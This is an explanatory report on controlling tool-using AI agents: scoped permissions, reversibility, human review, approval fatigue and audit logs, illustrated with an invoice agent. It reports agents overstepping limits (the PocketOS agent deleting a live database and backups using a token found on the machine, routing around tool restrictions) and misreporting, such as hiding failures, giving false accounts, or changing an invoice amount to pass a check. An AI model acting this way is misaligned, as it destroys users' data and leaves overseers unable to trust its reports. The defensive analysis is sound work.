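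Knowing which agent sent a request doesn't show whether that agent is allowed to carry it out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should decide whether to allow the action each time an agent calls a tool. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions its task requires. For example, a calendar assistant needs access to its user's meetings but not to everyone else's.

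Permissions should also expire with the task. An agent that checks its permissions only at start-up can keep using them after the reason for granting them has gone. A time limit helps, but an agent that makes five requests a second can still make 3,000 under a ten-minute permission. Limiting the permission to 20 requests prevents this. Tallam cites a formal proof by Parakhin that a limit on the number of actions also limits the unauthorised ones, however fast the agent works. A company can use both limits, so that the permission expires when either is reached.

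Other limits apply to the type of action or the amount. An agent might be allowed to draft a payment but not release it, or to propose payments of up to £5,000. A limit on each payment is easy to defeat, even by accident, because an agent can split one payment of £9,000 into three of £3,000. Tallam describes a similar attack that splits a request into subtasks that each look harmless but together break the rules. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Limits therefore need to cover totals, such as the amount per supplier per day.

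Separation of duties means that whoever prepares a record can't also approve it. Tallam traces its use in computer security to a 1987 model by Clark and Wilson. When an agent prepares the record, the approver, whether a person or a second agent, needs a separate login and access to the original documents, not just the first agent's summary. The approval should also apply to one exact version of the record, so that a later change to the amount or the bank account cancels the approval.

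### When one agent delegates to another

Surapani and colleagues describe a chain of authority that runs from a person, through the company operating the system, to a main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tools. In a well-designed system, authority narrows as it passes along the chain, but it can widen if each agent has its own standing permissions.

Suppose a clerk may propose payments of up to £2,000, while a purchasing agent that serves the whole department may propose up to £20,000. The clerk asks the agent for a payment of £8,000. If the payment system checks only the agent's permission, it accepts the request. Security specialists call the agent in this case a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority to do something for a user who has no right to do it.

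The six agencies describe a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and the company reviews its permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every request.

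The remedy is to pass the original requester's identity along the chain and apply the lowest limit in the chain at the final step, which here is the clerk's £2,000. This rule sometimes blocks legitimate work, such as when a sub-agent has to check a customer's credit file that the clerk isn't allowed to see. In that case, the company can let the sub-agent read the file but return only a yes or no.

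Delegation to another company's agent is harder to control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single organisation then governs the whole system. A company can cancel its own agent's permissions, but it can't delete what a supplier's agent has already stored.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had also deleted the backups.

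Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. While working on an unrelated problem, it found an access token (which works like a password for software) on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a delete command.

The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Someone who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but a request sent directly by software took effect at once and couldn't be undone.

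Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the backups had only looked unavailable, which conflicts with Crane's report that they were gone. Each company had an interest in how readers divided the blame, but Abdelwahab and Crane agree that the token allowed far more than its purpose required. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to requests from software too. The delay protects customers whatever the reason for a mistaken deletion, without relying on the model to behave better.

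### What can be undone

Actions fall into three groups according to how easily someone can undo them, and each group calls for different controls.

| Type of action | Examples | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A draft payment; an edit to a working copy | Let the agent proceed, and check the results before anyone uses them |
| Reversible at a cost | A posted ledger entry; an overpayment that the supplier will refund; a deletion with a working backup | Limit the amount and number, and check soon afterwards |
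| Irreversible | A leaked password; an email that someone has read; a deletion without a backup | Require a person's approval beforehand, or withhold the permission |

The same action can belong to different groups in different systems, as Railway's two ways of deleting data show. It also matters who can reverse the action. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on news reports of an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. Before giving an agent permission to change something, a company should check whether the agent, or somebody it can reach quickly, can change it back.

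Staging keeps an agent's changes separate from the live records until someone accepts them. A snapshot is a saved copy of the records at one moment, and rollback means restoring it. Rollback suits a working copy that only the agent uses, but in shared records it also removes any work other people have done since the snapshot. If an agent makes a mistake at ten o'clock and clerks enter 40 receipts by noon, restoring a snapshot from just before the mistake also deletes the receipts.

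Snapshots are also useless if the agent can delete them. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by alexeyondata, the operator of an online course platform, describes how a coding agent ran a command in February 2026 that removed the platform's whole infrastructure. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of student work, and its automatic snapshots. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that the operator couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. The operator now keeps backups outside the agent's tooling and restores one every day to check that it works.

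Neither method suits an entry that a company has already posted to its ledger. Companies usually correct it with a compensating entry, which cancels the effect of the wrong one. In the earlier supplier example, the agent posted £3,000 for an invoice of £3,600 and a month later posted the £600 credit note, which left the ledger at £46,100 instead of £46,700. The clerk posts a reversal of the £3,000 and then the real invoice for £3,600. This brings the balance to £46,700, and anyone can see the mistake and how she fixed it.

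She could get the same balance by deleting the £3,000 entry and entering £3,600 instead. But that would change the first month's closing balance from £46,700 to £47,300, and the company may already have reported the old figure. Nothing in the ledger would explain the difference. Deletion would also destroy the evidence of what the agent did, so an agent that posts entries should not have permission to delete them.

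### A study of 290 reports

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied how coding agents damage or leak their users' files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) They collected 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of these, 205 came from the software site GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws.

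The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work. People post about failures far more than about uneventful sessions, so the study can't show how often agents damage files, but it is better evidence of how the damage happens.

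A report could have more than one cause. The model contributed to 168 reports, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 28 reports, compaction had removed the user's instructions from the context. The software around the model contributed to 218. In 77 of those, the agent got past a restriction on one tool by using another, such as opening a forbidden file with a typed command. Filters that block particular commands have a similar weakness because many commands can delete a file. A company can avoid both problems by setting the limit on the record itself. For example, the accounting system can refuse all changes to bank details from the agent's login, whichever tool the agent uses.

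The approval process contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went through automatically, sometimes because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. It might show the command that starts a script but not which files the script would change.

Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved total or partial permanent loss. Agents were also poor at reporting the damage. Where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%.

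Zhong and colleagues then built a file system, YoloFS, that stages every change an agent makes. It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files have changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. Only the user can make the changes permanent. Staging can't undo reading a secret, so the system asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places. The user can turn each answer into a lasting rule.

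The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten tasks. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight and accepted the changes as normal in the other three. In one of those three, a script copied a program's source files to a new folder and then deleted the originals.

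The changes in those three tasks were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether people would notice them. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion easier to spot. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS cut the number of times the agent needed the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and the success rate stayed about the same (99%, compared with 98%). OpenAI's Codex, without YoloFS, also needed the user 0.4 times per task and completed every task. The advantage of YoloFS over Codex is therefore that users can see and undo changes, since both needed the user equally often.

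YoloFS covers only files, so a company has to build the equivalent of staging into its other systems. For payments, the equivalent is a queue of drafts.

### Permissions for an invoice agent

In this invented example, an agent matches suppliers' invoices with orders and delivery records, then proposes payments. It has its own login, which works only during the daily run and stops working after 500 requests. It can read the invoice mailbox, the orders, the delivery records and the list of approved suppliers. It can write to its own working folder and create draft payments.

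The agent can't release payments, post to the ledger, or change orders, delivery records or bank details. If it could edit the orders and delivery records that invoices are checked against, it could make any invoice match.

The payment system enforces the other limits. It rejects a draft if the invoice differs from the order by more than £50, and it takes the bank account from the supplier list. A clerk can release up to £5,000 per supplier per day. Above that, the finance manager must also approve the payment. One day's invoices might go as follows.

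| Invoice | What the agent finds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| £1,840 | It matches the order and the delivery | The agent drafts the payment and the clerk can release it |
| £4,950 | The order was for £4,500 | The system rejects the draft, and the buyer has to explain the £450 |
| £7,200 | It matches the order and the delivery | The agent drafts the payment; the clerk and the manager must both approve it |
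| £3,100 and £2,900 from one supplier | Both match | The agent drafts two payments; they total £6,000, so both people must approve them |
| £2,300 with new bank details | The amount matches | The draft shows the old account, and the clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file before releasing it |

Until the clerk releases a draft, anyone in the team can cancel it at no cost. After that, a mistake is harder to correct. If the £1,840 was a second payment for the same invoice, the company has to ask for a refund or deduct the amount from the next bill. Both payments stay in the ledger, with a new entry for the refund. If the money went to a fraudster, the company may never recover it.

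The company might later let software release matched invoices of up to £500 each without the clerk, up to a total of £2,000 a day. This limit has to cover all agents together, because otherwise five sub-agents could pay out £10,000 a day. If someone checks these payments every Friday, a faulty agent could pay out £10,000 over five working days before anyone looks. Checking every day would reduce that to £2,000. A limit of £400 a day with the weekly check would do the same, but the clerk would have to release more of the small invoices.

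## What human review can and cannot catch

Under most of the limits in the invoice example, the clerk decides whether to release a draft, and sometimes the manager must approve it too. The protection this gives depends on what they notice.

A chatbot user reads each reply before acting on it, so only one kind of checking is needed. An agent can be checked while it works (oversight) and after it finishes (review). Review shows the whole result, including whether its parts agree, but by then the agent has already taken all its actions. The FRC warns that an error found late may mean repeating an entire workflow. Oversight can catch the error sooner, but the person doing it sees unfinished work and has to interrupt their other tasks. An agent that can change records usually needs both oversight and review.

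### Choosing control points

The FRC says that control points occur when the system meets specified criteria, such as when the tool is about to take a certain action, an intermediate output is ready, or a certain amount of time or activity has passed. In its contract-review example, a control point also occurs when the tool requests help.

| The agent stops when | For the invoice agent | What can get past |
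|---|---|---|
| It wants to take a certain type of action | Before it drafts a first payment to any supplier | A harmful action that nobody put on the list |
| It has finished a certain file | After it matches invoices with orders, before it drafts payments | An error from an earlier file that makes this one look consistent |
| It has done a certain amount of work | After every 50 invoices | Anything that does harm between two stops |
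| It is unsure | When two invoices might be duplicates | A mistake the model makes confidently |

The last kind takes the least attention but depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. The firm in the FRC's example therefore tests the model on deliberately ambiguous contracts before approving the tool. This test is necessary because a model can make mistakes without signalling any uncertainty, as happened when repeated summaries dropped a project's requirements.

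The FRC leaves professionals to judge where to put control points, based on where errors are likely, whether a person could prevent them and how much harm they would do. The second factor is easy to neglect. A control point straight after the agent converted the supplier's statement would have given the clerk a good chance of catching the merged lines, but one at the end of the run would have been too late to help much.

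### The argument that approval is enough

Nothing changes until a person acts on a chatbot's advice or approves the action of an agent that has to ask first. Because a person makes the decision in both cases, having a human in the loop seems to make execution as safe as advice.

This is true only if the approver sees what matters, knows enough to judge it, has time to do so, and can still stop the action. The argument also overlooks that doing the work oneself gives a person a reason to look for evidence. The clerk who took the chatbot's advice phoned the warehouse for evidence because she was about to post the entry under her own name. Someone who approves a finished entry doesn't have to look for any.

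### What the reviewer sees

Agents usually give people a record of their steps to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested how useful such records are in three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, a long list of steps mixed with summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The extra confidence is a drawback if it makes people less likely to check again.

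People may not notice when they stop checking properly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of how 12 people use AI in everyday life, followed by an experiment in which 36 participants programmed with a coding agent. The 12 could describe having checked less carefully, but they hadn't necessarily noticed it at the time. Twelve people are too few to show how common the problem is, but the finding suggests that a firm shouldn't measure the quality of its reviews by asking the reviewers.

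An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for the records. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons that didn't reflect what drove their actions. They recommend checking agents' accounts against the raw record of actions. But when an agent posts thousands of entries, nobody can check them all.

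### How many entries to check

Suppose an agent posts 10,000 entries in a month and 1% of them are wrong. A clerk picks 25 at random and checks each against its invoice. The chance that all 25 are right is 0.99^25, or about 78%, so she will probably find no errors even though the books contain 100.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, she needs a sample large enough that the chance of missing them all, 0.99^n for a sample of n entries, is at most 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.99 gives 298.1, so she has to check 299 entries. If errors were rarer, she would need a larger sample.

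| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that a sample of 25 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

A clean sample of 25 entries is therefore weak evidence. Even if 11% of all entries were wrong, the clerk would find no errors in the sample about one time in 20.

These figures assume that she recognises every wrong entry she looks at. If she recognises only half of them, the share of entries she would identify as wrong falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the sample has to grow from 299 to 598. She also can't tell from one error how many there are or how much money they involve, so she should check the largest entries whatever the sample shows.

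Checking a few entries for each rule is more efficient than random sampling when many errors have the same cause, as they often will if an agent applies a saved rule. Suppose the agent used 12 new rules this month, one of which is wrong every time. Checking two entries for each rule means 24 checks, and two of them will be of wrong entries. If the bad rule affected 1% of entries, a random sample of about the same size has only a 22% chance of including any of them. The system has to record which rule the agent used for each entry, and the clerk still needs some random checks for errors with causes nobody thought of. Software can compare the amounts and dates on all 10,000, which leaves her more time for entries that need judgement.

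### Two failures of review

A reviewer can look at an error without recognising it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong. The FRC lists it among the causes of bad decisions at control points, along with lack of technical knowledge and failure to understand the task's purpose. Two cases from 2025 and 2026 show how much the underlying problem can vary.

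In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the IT system that enforces obligations on people receiving unemployment benefits. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors in the report's references, and DEWR (2025) later released the list with its letters to Deloitte. The report cited two books by the legal academic Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. She confirmed that neither book existed. An article by Carolyn Adams didn't appear to exist either. An article by Terry Carney was real, but the report gave the wrong title, and the journalist questioned whether the article supported Deloitte's point. A search would reveal that a book doesn't exist, but someone has to read an article to check whether it supports a claim. On 27 August the journalist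 sent DEWR a second query, about the report's citations of court cases.

Deloitte (2025) told Australia's Department of Finance in a letter on 2 September that its team had used generative AI just before issuing the report, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The whole team had received training that stressed checking AI output against source materials. According to the letter, people reviewed the output as they had been trained to and corrected some errors but missed others.

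DEWR replied that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors, and asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. On 14 October Deloitte's chief executive wrote to the department to apologise, saying that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). This statement is hard to reconcile with the September letter. Whichever account is right, it seems unlikely that anyone looked up every reference before publication.

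The report needed more corrections after the first round. After a review under its chief risk officer, Deloitte sent DEWR a new version on 26 September, with corrected references and a corrected summary of the court case. Deloitte said its findings and recommendations hadn't changed. DEWR's notice for that version mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the report, the department replaced that version with another corrected one on 3 February 2026. The department didn't specify on the page what was wrong.

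The other case concerns a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected it in October 2025 and on 2 April 2026 sent it a warning letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The owner had told inspectors that the company used AI agents to write its product specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which set out how to make and check a product. The FDA found that nobody had adequately reviewed these documents, which was itself a violation. The law also required the company to validate its manufacturing process before selling its products, and it had not done so. The owner said she hadn't known this because the AI agent "never told" her.

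Better review of the AI's documents would not have fixed all of Purolea's problems. The inspector found insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms. It had also failed to review batch records before release, and the FDA doesn't say that AI wrote those records.

Deloitte's reviewers could have found the false references with a library catalogue. They needed a procedure that required someone to look up each source and record the check. Purolea's owner could have read every document carefully without noticing the missing requirement, because she didn't know it existed. She needed a reviewer who knew the regulations, or a list of legal requirements from a source other than the AI. The FDA told the company that if it resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output used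 for this work.

Neither case has documented evidence that an AI system changed a live record or took an action by itself. The AI produced text and people decided to use it, so both cases are closer to advisory use than to execution. They weaken the original argument in a different way, because even if approval did make execution as safe as advice, advice can go badly wrong.

### Loss of skill

People who have the necessary knowledge may lose it if they only supervise. Mitchell and colleagues base this claim on a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare occasion when it fails. In an accounts department, a clerk who has only approved reconciliations for two years may be slower to spot an odd credit note, and a trainee who starts by approving them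 may never learn to do one.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise one action in a long plan while the plan is still running. The difference is real, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose. Their paper argues a position and draws much of its evidence from other settings, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly a bookkeeper's judgement declines. Having staff regularly do some of the work without AI is a sensible precaution whatever the exact rate.

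### Approving hundreds of prompts

Even a skilled reviewer can get tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

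Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts requests into categories) decides which actions to block. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed. Together, the two checks would have caught 943 commands, so adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

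Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. The testers also worked on made-up projects, so they had less to lose than someone protecting their own company's data. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But even if people caught three times as many of these commands in real work, they would still miss more than half.

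Data from real sessions is less clear. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

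The automated classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In a report on research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may then struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

### Watching and interrupting

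A person can let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong, instead of approving every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how often people do this, using millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The data came from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session, and from customers' own agents, where it sees only single tool calls.

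People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in, which doesn't necessarily mean they give up oversight.

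The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show that monitoring works, mainly because Anthropic counted interruptions and not the errors that users let through. Users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more intervention.

The agent also limits itself by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

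Among customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. People therefore seem to be least involved where the work is hardest to check afterwards. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Reviewers also have to interrupt an agent in time. The typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Someone who checks after half an hour can't take back an email that the agent sent in the first five minutes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of customers' tool calls were irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in its sample of nearly a million.

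Anthropic argues that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Its later experiment supports the point about approvals, but it doesn't follow that accountants can rely on monitoring. Nearly half of the tool calls in the study were for software engineering, where people can run a program to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking the output in finance may take considerable effort.

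### Making better use of a reviewer's attention

One remedy is to ask people to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than the discovery of a danger, but they show that people engage with plans. However, the agent may depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The workflow engine should therefore hold the agent to the approved plan. If the clerk approves a plan to draft 40 payments totalling £62,000, the engine should block a forty-first payment and any payment that would take the total above £62,000.

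Another remedy is to require approval only for consequential actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that referring more actions to a person can make a system less safe. The paper models a reviewer who tires and doesn't test real reviewers, but Anthropic's detection rates can illustrate the effect. Suppose ten of 500 daily drafts are bad. If the clerk has to review all 500 and catches 5% of the bad ones, she stops one every two days. If software sends her only the 40 riskiest, which include six of the bad ones, and she catches 17% of those six, she stops about one a day. She stops more bad drafts even though four never reach her, but about nine of the ten still get through, so approval can't be the only control on these payments.

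Reviewers can also judge an effect more easily than a command, but some prompts in Zhong and colleagues' study of damaged files showed only the command. A payment prompt should give the supplier, the amount and the account, and flag any change of account since the last payment. Related changes can go into one before-and-after comparison, which Mitchell and colleagues call batch review. The interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* is a reason for caution, since it made people faster but not more accurate.

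For the most important decisions, the reviewer can form a view before seeing the AI's answer. The FRC suggests that when AI generates a list of risks in a company's accounts, the auditor should identify the risks independently and then compare the two lists. This would not have helped Purolea's owner much, but it protects a competent reviewer from being led by a fluent answer. It also uses up much of the time the AI saves, so few firms will want to do it for routine work.

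Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks and rotation, including between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The clerk might approve the agent's reconciliations for three weeks and do some herself in the fourth, which would rest her attention and keep her in practice. They also advise against assigning review to anyone who benefits from approval, such as a manager whose bonus depends on closing the books quickly. These proposals are based on earlier research, and the paper doesn't test them on people overseeing agents.

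A firm can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known ones. Suppose it puts 20 wrong entries into a month's batch and the clerk finds 14, or 70%. If she also finds seven real errors, there were probably about ten in total, so about three remain. This estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such tests to judge staff, and that any measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. The firm also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove all 20 before anyone posts the batch, including the six the clerk missed.

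## What logs must record and what they prove

If a wrong payment gets past the clerk, someone has to work out later what happened. That may be an external auditor, who can't rely on the company's account alone. The auditor needs to know what was done, which system did it, what data it used, who authorised it and what the result was.

A session log, the time-ordered record of one run, is rarely enough for an outsider to follow a payment from the invoice to the bank. It might show that an agent drafted a payment of £1,840 at 10:14, but the order is in the purchasing system and the clerk's release is in the payment system. An audit trail links these records so that an outsider can trace the whole payment.

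### The minimum record

A log of advisory use usually needs to record only the prompt, the sources, the output and the person's decision. The person does the work, so the company's ordinary records cover the rest. When an agent does the work, its log has to supply the explanation a person could have given.

| What the auditor asks | After advice | After an agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The prompt, the output and the person's decision | Every tool call with its arguments and result, including errors and retries |
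| Which system did it? | The name of the tool | The versions of the model, the software around it and its instructions; any sub-agents |
| What data did it use? | The sources the person supplied or the tool cited | The files, searches and memory entries the agent read, as they were at the time |
| Who authorised it? | The person who did the work | Whoever set the goal; the agent's login and permissions; each approval and what the approver saw |
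| What was the result? | The person's own entries and documents | Each record before and after the change; the intermediate artefacts; the final status |

Failed attempts are easy to leave out of a log, but they can change the meaning of a successful one. In the earlier invoice example, the payment system rejected a £4,950 invoice for exceeding the £4,500 order by more than £50. Suppose the agent then entered the invoice as £4,550, which the system would accept. If the log recorded only successful drafts, a reviewer would see a payment within the limit and miss that the agent had changed the amount to get it accepted.

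If the agent used a saved rule, such as the one about references ending in C, the log should also record which session created that rule. It should record the exact version of each file the agent read. If it records only the name "statement.xlsx" and someone edits that file in March, nobody can tell from the log what the agent read in February.

### Five properties of an auditable agent

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five properties that a system needs before anyone can audit it properly:

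- Action recoverability means that the record includes every action that matters, with enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry for a database search without the search terms isn't detailed enough.
- Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes the stages around an action, such as retries, approvals and handovers to other agents.
- Policy checkability means that an auditor can determine from the record whether the agent followed a given rule.
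- Responsibility attribution means that the auditor can trace an action back through tools and sub-agents to the person who requested it.
- Evidence integrity means that the auditor can detect later changes to the record.

The five properties follow from what an audit has to establish: what action was taken, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and how far anyone can trust the evidence. Nian and colleagues argue that establishing each of these requires one of the properties, so a system that lacks any of them can't support a full verdict. They don't formally prove that the five are enough.

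Checking a log against a rule can show that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. In the invoice example, the finance manager has to approve larger payments. If the log shows that somebody approved each payment but not who, an auditor can't check the rule, however many entries the log has. To make its logs policy-checkable, the company should therefore start from its rules and list the fields needed to check each one.

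Missing stages in a log are hard to interpret. If a log contains no approval for a payment, either nobody approved it or the software didn't record the approval. Recording the start and end of each stage would help, because a start without an end shows that something went wrong or wasn't recorded.

The paper also reports three sets of measurements. The first, a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most (64%) concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues infer that such projects are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible but indirect, because the findings are security weaknesses rather than faults in logging.

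Speed is a poor reason not to keep detailed logs. A program named Aegis checked each tool call before it ran and wrote a signed record of it. In a test of 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The measured delay doesn't reflect the cost of storing the records for years or having people read them.

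To identify which agent wrote what when logs are missing, researchers hid a statistical signal in each agent's text. With four to six agents, they attributed 82 to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a test that removed every agent's identifier, the method's attribution score was 22 to 24%, compared with 0 to 4% for other methods. That is too low to decide which agent caused a wrong entry, and the method can't recover a missing approval.

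All three sets of results come from the researchers' own tools, and they haven't yet carried out a complete audit of one working system.

### Linking sessions to a finished outcome

A company can keep thousands of session logs and still not know which sessions affected a particular ledger entry. In *Agentic process evidence* (October 2026), Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog propose a way to make that link. They designed it mainly for program code but also apply it to customer support cases.

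Under the proposed format, a session log must contain an identifier, the name and version of the software that runs the agent, and a timeline of events. The events typically include the prompt, the model's reasoning text, each tool call and its result, and the final reply. Separate fields record the model the company requested and the model that responded, which is useful because the two can differ. But both fields are optional, so a log can follow the format without identifying the model. A company that adopts the design should make both fields compulsory.

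Applied to the monthly reconciliation of a supplier's account, the process would work as follows:

1. Software that the agent can't alter captures a log of each session.
2. When the work is finished, the result receives an identifier, such as a journal number in the ledger. This number often doesn't exist when the first session starts, so the software makes the link at the end.
3. The software calculates a digest of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. It lists the digests in a statement with the journal number, the accountable person and the start and end times, and signs the statement.
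4. A registry stores the logs and the statement.
5. Before the company relies on the result, a separate program finds the statement for that journal, and checks the signature and the digests. If anything is missing or doesn't match, it blocks the next step.

The company can also follow the link in the other direction. If a currency converter turns out to have been faulty since May, the company can find every session that used it, and from those sessions the journals it needs to correct.

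The last step is easy to misconfigure because, as Kainan and Hershman warn, GitHub counts a required check that reports "skipped" as passed. The program has to report a failure when there is no evidence, or a session without a log will pass more easily than one with a faulty log.

This design suits accounts less well than code, because a supplier's balance changes with every entry, while a saved change to a program is fixed and has its own digest. The company would have to attach the evidence to something that stays the same, such as a numbered journal or a saved copy of the reconciliation.

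Kainan and Hershman describe the components but report no results from using them, so their paper doesn't show how many sessions would not be captured or how often the checks would block legitimate work.

### A hash chain with four entries

A file's digest, or hash, shows whether someone has changed the file. A hash chain extends this to a growing log by calculating each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash. If e_i is entry number i and H is the hash function, then the entry's hash is h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i).

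In the earlier example, the invoice agent drafted payments of £1,840, £7,200, £3,100 and £2,900. To keep the arithmetic simple, let H multiply the previous hash by 7, add the amount, and take the remainder after dividing by 997. The first payment uses zero as its previous hash.

| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Hash (remainder after dividing by 997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,840 | 7 × 0 + 1,840 = 1,840 | 843 |
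| 2 | £7,200 | 7 × 843 + 7,200 = 13,101 | 140 |
| 3 | £3,100 | 7 × 140 + 3,100 = 4,080 | 92 |
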